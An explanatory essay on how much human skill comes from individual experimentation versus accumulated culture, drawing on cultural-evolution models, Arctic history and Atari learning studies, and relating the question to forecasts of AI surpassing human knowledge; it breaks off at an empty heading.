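# Learning by experiment and learning from written culture: what drives human performance, and what it implies for AI

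## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

People become good at tasks mainly by trying things and learning from what happens, and by learning what other people have already found out, much of it from writing. Psychologists, anthropologists and economists have long argued over how much each contributes. The question now also matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because it bears on whether AI systems can get beyond what humanity already knows, and how fast.

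### One person, four conditions

Take an adult who has never baked bread and has to produce a loaf, which a panel scores from 0 to 10. She might get one attempt with no help. She might first get a month of practice loaves, with nobody to ask and nothing to read, or a month with a shelf of baking books and no oven. Or she might get the books and the oven together. These scores are invented:

| | No practice | A month of practice |
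|---|---|---|
| **No books** | 1 | 4 |
| **A month with books** | 3 | 8 |

The practice column is learning by experiment, which means learning from the results of one's own trials, whether in play, practice or scientific tests. The results matter as much as the trials. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on expertise and reports that people who practise without feedback may simply repeat their mistakes. He adds that in some professions, experienced practitioners do little better than novices because the work gives them too little feedback. He reproduces a list of professions in which weather forecasters and livestock judges do well, while stock brokers and parole officers do badly. The baker does get feedback, because she can eat what she bakes.

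The books row represents written culture, which is knowledge that others have recorded and a reader can access, in books, manuals, journals, messages and web pages. Reading is one kind of social learning, which means learning from other people in any way, including watching them and taking lessons. Spending a morning beside a professional baker would be social learning without written culture, and the table has no cell for it.

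Her unaided score is 1 and not 0 because she starts with a prior, which is whatever a learner already assumes or knows before meeting the task. She has eaten bread, knows that ovens burn, and can tell a raw loaf from a cooked one. Other people taught her much of that, and other people also milled the flour and built the oven. So even the practice-only cell includes some social learning, which an experimenter can't remove by taking away her books for a month.

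She reaches only 3 from books alone, partly because of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not put into words and usually pass on by contact or practice. Bakers judge by feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and that feel is hard to convey in writing. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. He didn't know why he had given the order and at first put it down to extrasensory perception. The cues came out in a later interview. Water had barely affected the fire, and the room was much too hot and quiet for a small kitchen fire.

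Tacit skill once looked like a barrier to machines too. In a 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer writing out the rules. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, proved this assumption wrong over the following decade.

The four scores also show why "how much comes from books?" has no single answer. Practice adds 3 points without books (4 − 1) and 5 points with them (8 − 3). Reading adds 2 points without practice and 4 with it. Together they add 7 points, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate gains. This joint term of 2 points (8 − 4 − 3 + 1) appears only when she has both. Reading therefore accounts for two sevenths of her improvement if it is added before practice, and four sevenths if it is added after.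 When the joint term is large, experiment may still matter a lot even if books are shown to matter a great deal.

### Sample efficiency

The table shows scores after a fixed amount of practice. One can also fix the score and measure the practice needed to reach it. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Control of Robotic Manipulation* (2021) uses the term in much this way for robots, to describe how much data they must collect to accomplish the task.

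Write n(s) for the number of trials a learner needs to reach score s. To compare two learners, divide one n(s) by the other. Suppose that Ana has baked a hundred cakes but no bread, and that Ben has never baked anything. These numbers are invented too:

| Target score | Ana's loaves | Ben's loaves | Ben ÷ Ana | Ben ÷ Ana, counting Ana's 100 cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
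| 7 | 12 | 24 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

At a target of 4, Ana is five times as sample-efficient as Ben. At a target of 9, she learns more slowly than he does, perhaps because some cake habits are wrong for bread. If her cakes count as experience, Ben is more sample-efficient at every score, by a factor of ten at the lowest. The last two columns describe the same bakers and differ only in what counts as experience. The same choice arises, with far larger totals, whenever someone compares a person with an AI system, because a person's childhood and a program's reading might or might not count as earlier experience.

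The dependence on the target score is easy to find in published results. *HuMam* (2025), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, compares a new controller with a baseline. To reach a return (the total reward collected in an attempt) of 240, the baseline needed 18.2 million samples and the new controller 15.8 million, a ratio of 1.15. To reach 260, they needed 35.0 million and 20.2 million, a ratio of 1.73. The baseline's peak return averaged about 270. It never reached 280 in training, so it has no n(s) for that target and the ratio can't be computed. Sample efficiency measures how quickly a learner reaches a given score, but a quick learner can still have a lower maximum score than a slow one.

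Another difficulty in comparing people with programs is that researchers often score them differently. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) scores a person by the move that starts their first run of ten or more correct moves. For programs, which can play any number of rounds, it totals the errors over 4,000 or 60,000 rounds. In its examples, one person scores 34 and one program scores 305, but the ratio of these scores is meaningless because they measure different things.

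*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) does put people and programs on one scale across 90 video games. Its measure multiplies the fraction of a game's levels completed by the levels completed per step:

κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

That is fairer, but it combines how far a player got with how fast. A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps has κ = 0.005, and so does a player who finishes four of the five in 640 steps and never solves the last. κ therefore doesn't show the difference between these two players, which matters most for judging whether AI levels off.

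### How programs practise and read

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives an observation and a reward at each step, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This is the machine version of learning by experiment, though researchers often add human help. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) surveys programs that also learned from people's feedback, preferences and high-level goals.

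Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the program does, and the rules of the game determine who won, so the program needs no record of human play. Self-play is the closest thing in AI to the practice-only cell.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. ANU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of university notes, gives the usual order as next-word prediction on nearly all available written material, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. When the model meets a new task, what it learned from text already serves as its prior. A low count of trials on that task therefore makes it look like a better learner than it is, just as the bread-only count does for Ana.

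### Why forecasters ask

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI will develop, suggested in *Promising research projects* (2018) that individual intelligence may not explain human success. The explanation might instead be the ability to accrue culture and technology, or communication and group memory. This possibility weakens an argument that AI could improve suddenly. According to that argument, human and chimpanzee brains are similar, yet humans have been radically more successful, so a small change in brain design seems to have greatly improved mental performance. AI researchers might then stumble on an equally sudden gain near human level. But if culture or communication explains human success, a slightly better brain improves performance much less on its own.

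The group had made the same point that February in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. It also objected that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans are good at. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people is weak evidence about what happens when engineers aim at those abilities from the start, and a chimpanzee-sized brain built for human pursuits might be humanlike and only somewhat worse. AI Impacts judged the ape argument weak but thought further research could rescue it. One question it wanted answered was whether individual cognition or the sharing of innovations accounts for human success.

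Carried over from apes to AI, that question gives two hypotheses.

The individual-learner hypothesis is that human ability comes mainly from a brain that learns a lot from a few trials. Sotala describes the room for improvement this way, asking how much better than humans an AI could become at using small amounts of data to predict which actions serve its goals. If that ability is what matters, an AI that learns better than we do might pass us quickly. The hypothesis predicts that people on an unfamiliar task do nearly as well from practice alone as from practice plus advice, and that losing access to journals does researchers little harm. It also predicts that programs trained without human data soon match those trained with it, and that each improvement in how well machines learn quickly leads to performance above ours.

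The accumulated-knowledge hypothesis attributes human performance mainly to everything people collectively know, which is more than any one person knows and more than has been written down. It draws on the theory of cumulative culture, which holds that people improve knowledge over generations until no individual could have worked it out alone. Vinding (2020) applies the idea to forecasting in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that early humans presumably had roughly our potential for mathematics and science but could not use it without a surrounding culture to teach them.

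If that is right, solo learners should stall early, and a page of good advice should replace many trials. In a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant inherits something from the previous one and passes it on, later participants should do better than anyone working alone. Programs that start from nothing should succeed mainly where trials take very little time and few resources. An AI that has read everything should improve quickly, level off near the best humans, and improve further only when it can run experiments. *You can't skip exploration* explains the last prediction by arguing that even the best reasoner in the world, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to do research to discover anything new, though better reasoning would help it choose better experiments.

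The levelling-off is open to dispute even if culture explains nearly everything about us. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* observes that people write down events they could not have predicted, as when a nurse records a blood result that surprised everyone on the ward. A program that learned to predict such entries well would have to understand more than the people who wrote them. Whether present designs and data are enough for this is a separate question, according to the same page, and a later note to it reports signs of novel mathematical work by AI systems.

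A sudden jump in AI ability would not necessarily support the individual-learner hypothesis. No person has read more than a small fraction of what has been written. If accumulated knowledge is what makes people capable, a program that learned from all of it could overtake individual experts very abruptly. The two hypotheses differ more on what would happen after that.

Both explanations can be partly true. Someone had to run the experiments reported in journals, so individual learning adds to public knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which public knowledge erodes when people rely on AI and put less effort into learning for themselves. The balance probably also varies by field, since a game of chess can take seconds and a drug trial takes years.

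### Three bars

"Going beyond human knowledge" could mean clearing any of three bars, and people who disagree about AI are sometimes talking about different ones.

The lowest is usually the best individual: the AI does the task better than any living person.

Another bar is everything written down, meaning the level someone could reach with the entire written record in mind at once, which no human has ever had. If two facts appear in journals with no readers in common, an AI that connects them has outdone every individual without adding an observation to the record. This bar is hard to place in mathematics, because every theorem follows from axioms already in print, yet nobody would say that an unproved theorem is already known. An AI could also clear this bar and still fall short of the best individual. A machine that knew every baking book ever printed might bake worse than a village baker,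 because some of the baker's knowledge is tacit and was never written down.

The remaining bar is what humanity could find out with more time. That bar moves over time, so it needs a date. AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and we can use the same unit here. An AI that found in one year what human researchers would have needed twenty years to find would be nineteen years ahead of them, even if people could eventually have found everything it did.

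## The case that accumulated culture explains human success

Humans occupy a wider range of the earth than any other land vertebrate. Modern people spread out of Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago they lived in nearly every habitat on land except Antarctica and some Pacific islands. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people survive by learning from each other and drawing on cumulative culture, and they think cleverness isn't enough. Their view is the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis applied to human evolution. The individual-learner hypothesis is that people are cleverer than other animals and can work out how to live wherever they arrive.

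### Cleverness or inheritance

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, makes the case for cleverness by arguing that foragers needed a great deal of intelligence. Apart from fruit, nearly all food is part of some other organism, which has evolved speed, armour or poison to avoid being eaten. Those defences change over many generations, whereas a person can devise a trap, or a way of soaking out a poison, within a lifetime. The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore called this way of living by cause-and-effect reasoning and cooperation the "cognitive niche". Pinker is responding to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection alongside Darwin but thought it could not have produced abstract intelligence, because early humans had no use for such intelligence.

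One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an active burrow by the insects around its mouth, filled it with smoke from burning termite nests and sealed the other entrances. They dug several holes but found nothing. One man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The use of the vine looks improvised, but the man may have learned it from an older hunter.

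Pinker also cites figures on hunter-gatherer men, who eat more calories than they produce until they are 18 and reach their peak output at 32. Hunting takes years to learn, but these figures don't separate practice from instruction.

He proposes genetics as a stricter test. If people evolved for the cognitive niche, many genes that affect intelligence, language or sociality should show signs of past selection. The early finds he lists include FOXP2, a gene whose mutation impairs speech and grammar. Such signs would be evidence against the view that the human mind is entirely a product of cultural evolution. They are much weaker evidence against Boyd and colleagues, who also believe that natural selection shaped the human mind, though for learning from others. Boyd and colleagues also accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee.

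Boyd and colleagues prefer to argue from how much foragers have to know. They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there sewed parkas from caribou skins that they took in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They burned seal fat in soapstone lamps, since there were no trees, and speared seals through breathing holes in the ice. They made bows from driftwood, horn and antler, which snap under strong bending, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of the bow, where the stretching is greatest. Boyd and colleagues don't think one person could work all of this out alone.

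Pinker accepts that the Inuit inherited their parkas and harpoons. In his account, language spares each person from repeating other people's trial and error, and know-how is excellent to trade because a teacher still has it after sharing it. The cognitive niche and cultural niche views differ on whether anyone has to understand the technology. On the first view, some people work out why a technique is better and pass on that understanding. On the second, people copy whoever is most successful, with small variations, and good designs can accumulate without anyone knowing why they are good.

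Food taboos in Fiji seem to favour the cultural view. Fijian women avoid certain toxic sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding, which reduces fish poisoning. They share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Someone who understood the danger may still have invented the taboos, with the explanation getting lost later, so the evidence is more about how people maintain a practice than how they first arrive at it. A later experiment with a wheel was designed to test whether a technology can improve in the hands of people who don't understand it.

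Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is a stronger example. Extensive leaching and toasting make it edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* retells Henrich's point that cyanide at levels too low to taste does serious harm over the long term. Somebody who experimented by skipping a step and tasting the result would wrongly conclude that the step was useless, because the harm takes years to appear. She would do better to copy her elders without asking why.

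Henrich extends the argument to fire and stone tools in *The Secret of Our Success*. According to a *Book Review* on the Living Ideas site, he doubts that even educated modern people could invent either by intelligence alone, and he considers the start of cumulative cultural learning the turning point in human evolution.

Both sides could cite the kayak keel as evidence, because it began with one hunter reasoning about causes, but the decisive improvement came from others copying him badly. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from kayaks, which veered off course as soon as the hunter put down his paddle to aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway.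 Their rudders were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. This happened to steady the kayak well enough to shoot from, and other hunters improved the design over the next 50 years.

### Why cheap copying gains a population nothing

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that copying doesn't necessarily make a species do better, even though it usually takes less effort than finding out for oneself. Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose members either learn for themselves or copy a random member of the previous generation.

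Suppose the right behaviour pays 10, the wrong one pays nothing, and finding the right one costs 4. A snerdwump that learns for itself then nets 6. Copying is free, but the environment has a 10% chance per generation of changing in a way that makes old information worthless. A copier may have copied a copier, who copied another, and so on back to somebody who actually looked. The longer this chain, the likelier it is that the environment has changed since. If a share p of the population copies, and u is the chance of a change per generation, Rogers's algebra gives the chance that a copier's information is still good:

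(1 − p)(1 − u) ÷ (1 − p(1 − u))

With u = 0.1, the payoffs come out as follows.

| Share of population copying | Chance a copier is right | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

While copiers are rare, they do better than individual learners, so natural selection increases their share. The share stops growing at 83%, where copiers are right only 60% of the time and average 6, the same as individual learners. The population also averaged 6 before copying evolved, so it ends up no better off. Its average reaches 7.1 while copying is spreading, but it can't stay there because each additional copier still does better by copying than by learning individually.

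Rogers's own payoffs differ slightly. In his model, a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, and outdated information is right half the time by chance. Copiers are then right 80% of the time when selection stops, and the average payoff is still 6.

The result matters to the dispute because supporters of the cognitive niche had explained culture as a way of sharing the effort of discovery among many people. Boyd and colleagues answer that copiers who only save themselves the effort of learning are free riders, and that free riders multiply until free riding no longer has any advantage. Culture can raise a population's average fitness only if it also helps the population produce good information.

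### Copy first, then experiment

A snerdwump is a copier or an experimenter for life, which is hardly realistic. *Rogers paradox a solution* observes that most organisms able to learn individually can also learn socially, probably by the same underlying mechanisms. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, therefore added a learner that copies first and experiments only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If copying is right 60% of the time, its average payoff is:

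0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 8.4

That is more than the 6 everyone else gets. For any reliability r, the payoff is 6 + 4r, so copying first is worthwhile as long as trying out a copied behaviour reduces the payoff by less than 4r, which is 2.4 here.

Copying also becomes more than 60% reliable once everybody learns this way. Everyone ends up with the right behaviour, by copying or by experiment, so copying fails only when the environment has changed since the previous generation. If the chance of such a change is u = 0.1, copying becomes 90% reliable and the average rises to 9.6.

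These results fit into the same four cells as the baker's scores. A population that neither copies nor experiments gets 0. If everyone only experiments, it gets 6, and if everyone only copies, it ends up at 0 because all the information eventually becomes outdated. Doing both brings 9.6, which is 3.6 more than the sum of the separate gains. Copying and experiment can partly replace each other for a single snerdwump, but they are complements for the population as a whole. Copying is worthless unless somebody experiments, and experimenting yields less if everyone has to do all of it themselves.

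The arithmetic holds only if learners notice when a copied behaviour has failed and have time to try again. Manioc processing doesn't meet these conditions. Enquist and colleagues also allow for individual learning that sometimes misses the best behaviour and copying that is sometimes inaccurate. In their model, the copy-first strategy always outperforms pure copying. It also competes well with other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying is much more demanding than experimenting.

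Other proposed solutions to Rogers' paradox also combine copying with individual learning. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, compared learners that copy first with learners that follow other rules, in a model where location matters. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* models learners with limited mental resources in a more complicated environment, and finds that those who combine the two kinds of learning raise the population's average fitness. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes most real human learning as a hybrid, and argues that trial and error works best within an arrangement such as an apprenticeship.

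These models treat behaviour as either right or wrong, but a bow can always be improved a little. Rogers listed such improvement among the things he had left out. His snerdwumps never improve what they copy, so their information can only lose value. Boyd and colleagues explain that, close to a decent design, about half of all small random changes help, while a large change helps only if it points towards the distant optimum. Somebody who inherits a good bow can therefore improve it through small changes, whereas somebody starting from nothing needs large changes, which mostly fail. If people also copy the best archer they know, they will pick up the feature that matters along with several that don't, and the design still improves.

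Allowing improvement also changes which strategies win, so a rule that resolves the paradox when behaviour is simply right or wrong won't necessarily evolve when knowledge accumulates. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Eriksson, Miu and colleagues (2024) ran a computer tournament between programs that decided when to learn something new and when to refine what they already had. Refined behaviour brought greater rewards as learners converged on a few successful options, and these complex products favoured blind copying. Critical learners, who do well in simple settings, may be too sceptical when tools are elaborate.

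### Population size and the loss of skills

If skill builds up by copying the most skilled person around, a larger population should have a more skilled person to copy. Henrich (2004) turned this idea into an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Everyone in a population of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount a, and their results vary with a spread b. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a learner occasionally surpasses the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake.

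On that curve, the best of N people stands on average b × ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of the best person by a − 0.577b, where 0.577 is a constant that belongs to the curve. Subtract the loss from the head start and the change in average skill per generation is:

change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

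N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

A skill with a/b = 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a/b = 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the requirement by 2.7. About one copy in 1,100 is better than the original for the easier skill, compared with one in 8,100 for the harder skill, so a small population may go generations without producing an improvement. A larger spread b helps, because people who make very different mistakes give the next generation more to choose from than people who all make the same one.

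Henrich applied the equation to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the entire Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. Earlier Tasmanians had some of the missing items. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish, which had supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat, disappear at around the same time. Stone tools improved slightly over this period.

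Henrich estimated N by starting with the 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He halved this because men and women did different work, halved it again to exclude children, and subtracted a fifth for older people unlikely to learn anything new, which left 800 learners. The table compares this with an invented population of 5,000 learners, such as a network that included part of the mainland, with b set to 1.

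| | 5,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier skill (a = 7)** | +2.09 | +0.26 |
| **Harder skill (a = 9)** | +0.09 | −1.74 |

The larger network slowly improves at both the easier and the harder skill. After isolation, the easier skill still improves while the harder one decays, which is the pattern Henrich sees in the stone and bone tools.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Some archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians lost much that they needed. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre on the skin may have protected people from the weather better than clothes. Allen thought that giving up fish made sense where seals and mutton birds were plentiful. Bassett proposed that the Tasmanians had never fished, and that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the record long after fish bones stop, and that his argument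 doesn't depend on fishing.

Henrich's main reply to the idea that the Tasmanians' simple toolkit was a sensible choice is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania and offered similar food. The Fuegians had bows, nets, bird snares, barbed harpoons and sewn canoes. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. If such equipment were pointless on a cold, wet coast, they would have had little reason to make it. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north, as his model would require. But the two places differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that population was the cause.

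In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen objects that the model itself makes strong assumptions about how skill varies between people and how selectively they learn. On Henrich's curve, the best of 800 people stands 5.2 standard deviations above the average. On an ordinary bell curve the figure is about 3.2, which would leave a much smaller head start to offset the losses from copying. The model also assumes that everyone finds and copies the best person in the population. A learner choosing among twenty acquaintances has a head start of only 3.0b in that generation, instead of 6.7b.

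Henrich had already considered one kind of unselective learner, the child who copies a parent. Under his formula, if people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, change is slower but the critical population size stays the same. This result assumes that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average. But Henrich explains in the same paper that a learner with only one model to copy should end up worse than average. If that also holds for children copying their parents, the critical population is larger than his formula implies.

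*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without his equation, starting from the assumption that useful inventions are rare. If they are, small isolated societies will invent little and will lose complex technology through bad luck or incomplete teaching. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on social structure than on population size. They argue that hunter-gatherers' movement between camps and cooperation with non-relatives created the conditions for accurate teaching and recombination of ideas to evolve.

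Vaesen went further in 2016. He and his co-authors had little confidence that population size explains the changes in cultural complexity that archaeologists have identified, in Tasmania or elsewhere.

A more basic weakness is that nobody has measured a or b for a bone tool or a fishing net, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Without those measurements, the model fits Tasmania too easily, because any skill that survived could have had a ratio below about 7.3 and any skill that vanished could have had a higher one. The timing also fits poorly, since bone tools lasted for more than 6,000 years after the seas rose, but a skill losing 1.74 units per generation would be gone almost at once. A decline that slow would require a ratio barely above the threshold, or one that fell as the tools became simpler, which is roughly what Henrich supposes. The equation explains well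 why population could matter, but it adds little to the archaeological evidence that it did matter in Tasmania.

### Brains, children and apes

Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich (2018) simulated what they call the cultural brain hypothesis to try to explain why people need such large brains if they depend so heavily on culture. In the simulation, individuals are born, learn, migrate between groups, and then survive or die. Knowledge about the environment helps them survive, and a bigger brain can hold more of it, but bigger brains are harder to feed, to give birth to and to develop. Each individual gains knowledge by working things out alone or by learning from others.

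In the right conditions, brain size and social learning reinforce each other. A group with more knowledge gives a good social learner more to acquire, so the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks, and larger brains allow the group to hold more knowledge. The same process leads to longer childhoods and larger groups. With some settings, the simulated species ends up with far more knowledge than its members could plausibly have produced by learning on their own. Those settings are restrictive, which may be why only one species like us exists.

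This weakens any argument that large human brains prove individual cleverness came first, but it doesn't show that culture caused brains to grow. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, lists the cultural niche among many explanations of human evolution, including one in which large brains evolved for alliance and deception within groups. The simulation also requires individual learning at the start, because social learners must have something worth copying.

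Comparing children with apes is a more direct test, because young children have had less time to learn from their culture. In one type of experiment that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some actions that plainly do nothing. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so become more efficient than the children. Psychologists have found that children copy in this way in both Western and small-scale societies.

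The chimpanzee has the better strategy for this box, because a learner who can see what each step does wastes effort by copying them all. The child's strategy of copying every step would be better for manioc, where the learner can't see what each step does. The experiment doesn't show why the children copy everything, though. A child might copy a pointless action to please an adult without believing that it works.

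Children learn from others far better than apes do from a very early age. It is less clear whether they are also much better at learning alone. Testing adults can't settle this, because much of what looks like an adult's intelligence came from other people. The difference in social learning isn't absolute, though. In 2011 Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which animals built up complex behaviour that individuals couldn't learn on their own, but in 2024 researchers reported that bumblebees and chimpanzees had learned from others what they had failed to invent. This removes one proposed dividing line between people and other animals, but learning one such behaviour is much less than adding to it for hundreds of generations.

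### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

Explorers stranded where other people lived comfortably more closely resemble the baker with no books and no teacher. Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, and ice trapped his ships off King William Island, where the Inuit made their parkas and sinew-backed bows. Boyd notes in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to learn. They also had an extensive library, but it evidently lacked the knowledge they needed.

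Starting in 1903, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the local Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew completed the passage. Boyd and colleagues treat the contrast as a natural experiment and mention Burke and Wills's fatal expedition into the Australian outback as a similar case.

Such cases are suggestive, but they have several confounders. Lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's crew, and sick, starving men are poor experimenters. The expedition also had to feed 129 men in a harsh habitat where the Inuit lived in small groups. The sailors lacked years of practice as well as instruction, and Pinker's figures suggest that a hunter needs many years before he can feed himself. Amundsen's success with two winters of teaching weakens that last explanation but doesn't rule it out, because his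 expedition differed from Franklin's in other ways too. Historians are also drawn to disasters, so a count of the travellers who improvised successfully might give a different impression.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost important skills even though they had grown up in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and most knowledgeable people, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found a community without kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), whose snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep in heat. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few char, though the fish were plentiful in local streams. They remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not make them.

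Around 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. Their new kayaks resembled the large, broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which is good evidence that they learned the design from the newcomers instead of recovering it themselves.

Here, too, several things changed at once. The epidemic killed people as well as removing their knowledge, which left fewer people to hunt, build or experiment, and disease alone could have reduced the population. The migrants added to the population as well as bringing new tools. Still, the forty-year gap is hard to explain if individual ingenuity keeps people supplied with technology. These experienced Arctic hunters knew that a kayak was possible and roughly what it was for, and they had good reason to want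 one.

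## Experiments on learning a new video game with and without advice

The epidemic in north-west Greenland took away people, tools and knowledge together, so nobody can tell how much the loss of knowledge alone mattered. An unfamiliar video game makes it easier to isolate the effect of knowledge. A researcher can give the manual to only some players, count how often each player dies in the game, and have a program play the same game. But most people can master these games alone in minutes, and they couldn't learn to live on King William Island that way.

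### Frostbite with and without the manual

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games that was new to them. The researchers told players only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Everyone had to play for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores. The researchers compared the players' scores with published scores for a double deep Q-network (DDQN) after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. A DDQN is a reinforcement learning program whose neural network estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring.

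In all four games, people took only a few minutes to beat the scores the program reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. 115 hours is 460 times as long as even the full 15 minutes people played. The researchers deliberately chose two games in which people also beat the score at which the program levelled off (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the program ended up ahead (Amidar and Stargunner).

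The curves make people look slightly better than they were. Newcomers reached the "expert" benchmark in three of the four games, but that benchmark is a professional tester's average, while each point on the curves is a player's best score so far, which can never fall. People also started out able to see, while the program had to learn to process images from scratch, as Tsividis and colleagues point out.

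They tested advice on Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes and has to avoid hostile animals. One group had no help, another read the game's original manual and answered questions on it, and another watched a fairly good player for 86 seconds. A further group had no help and played with the animals blurred. These are the scores from each person's first game:

| Condition | People | Mean score | 95% interval |
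|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| No help, animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched a player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Reading the manual multiplied the average first score by five. Tsividis and colleagues equate about 1,000 points with five minutes of ordinary play, so both the readers and the viewers started roughly where an unaided player would be after five minutes. Readers outscored viewers by 704 points, but that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

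The viewers might simply have copied a successful player's moves. The manual mostly described the objects and the goal, so its readers had few moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people used the information to build a mental model of the game and then planned with it.

The paper reports only the first-game scores for these groups, although everyone went on to play for 15 minutes, so we can't tell whether the readers stayed ahead or the others caught up. Like the baker's table before any practice, the experiment compares reading with not reading, but it doesn't measure how much reading adds after a month of practice. The five minutes also doesn't include the time spent reading the manual. The manual clearly saved readers some failed attempts, which are harmless in Frostbite but would be dangerous in the real Arctic.

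A newer experiment suggests that the benefits of watching can be narrow. Johanson, Wessels and Friehs (2026), in *Watching to win*, used a clone of Super Hexagon, a fast game of dodging obstacles. People who played once, watched a recording and played again did better than people who played twice without watching, but only if the recording showed the same sequence of obstacles they were about to face. People who spent the whole time playing improved the most. The Frostbite viewers had also watched the same game they later played, so their advantage might not have carried over to a different one.

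### What players already know

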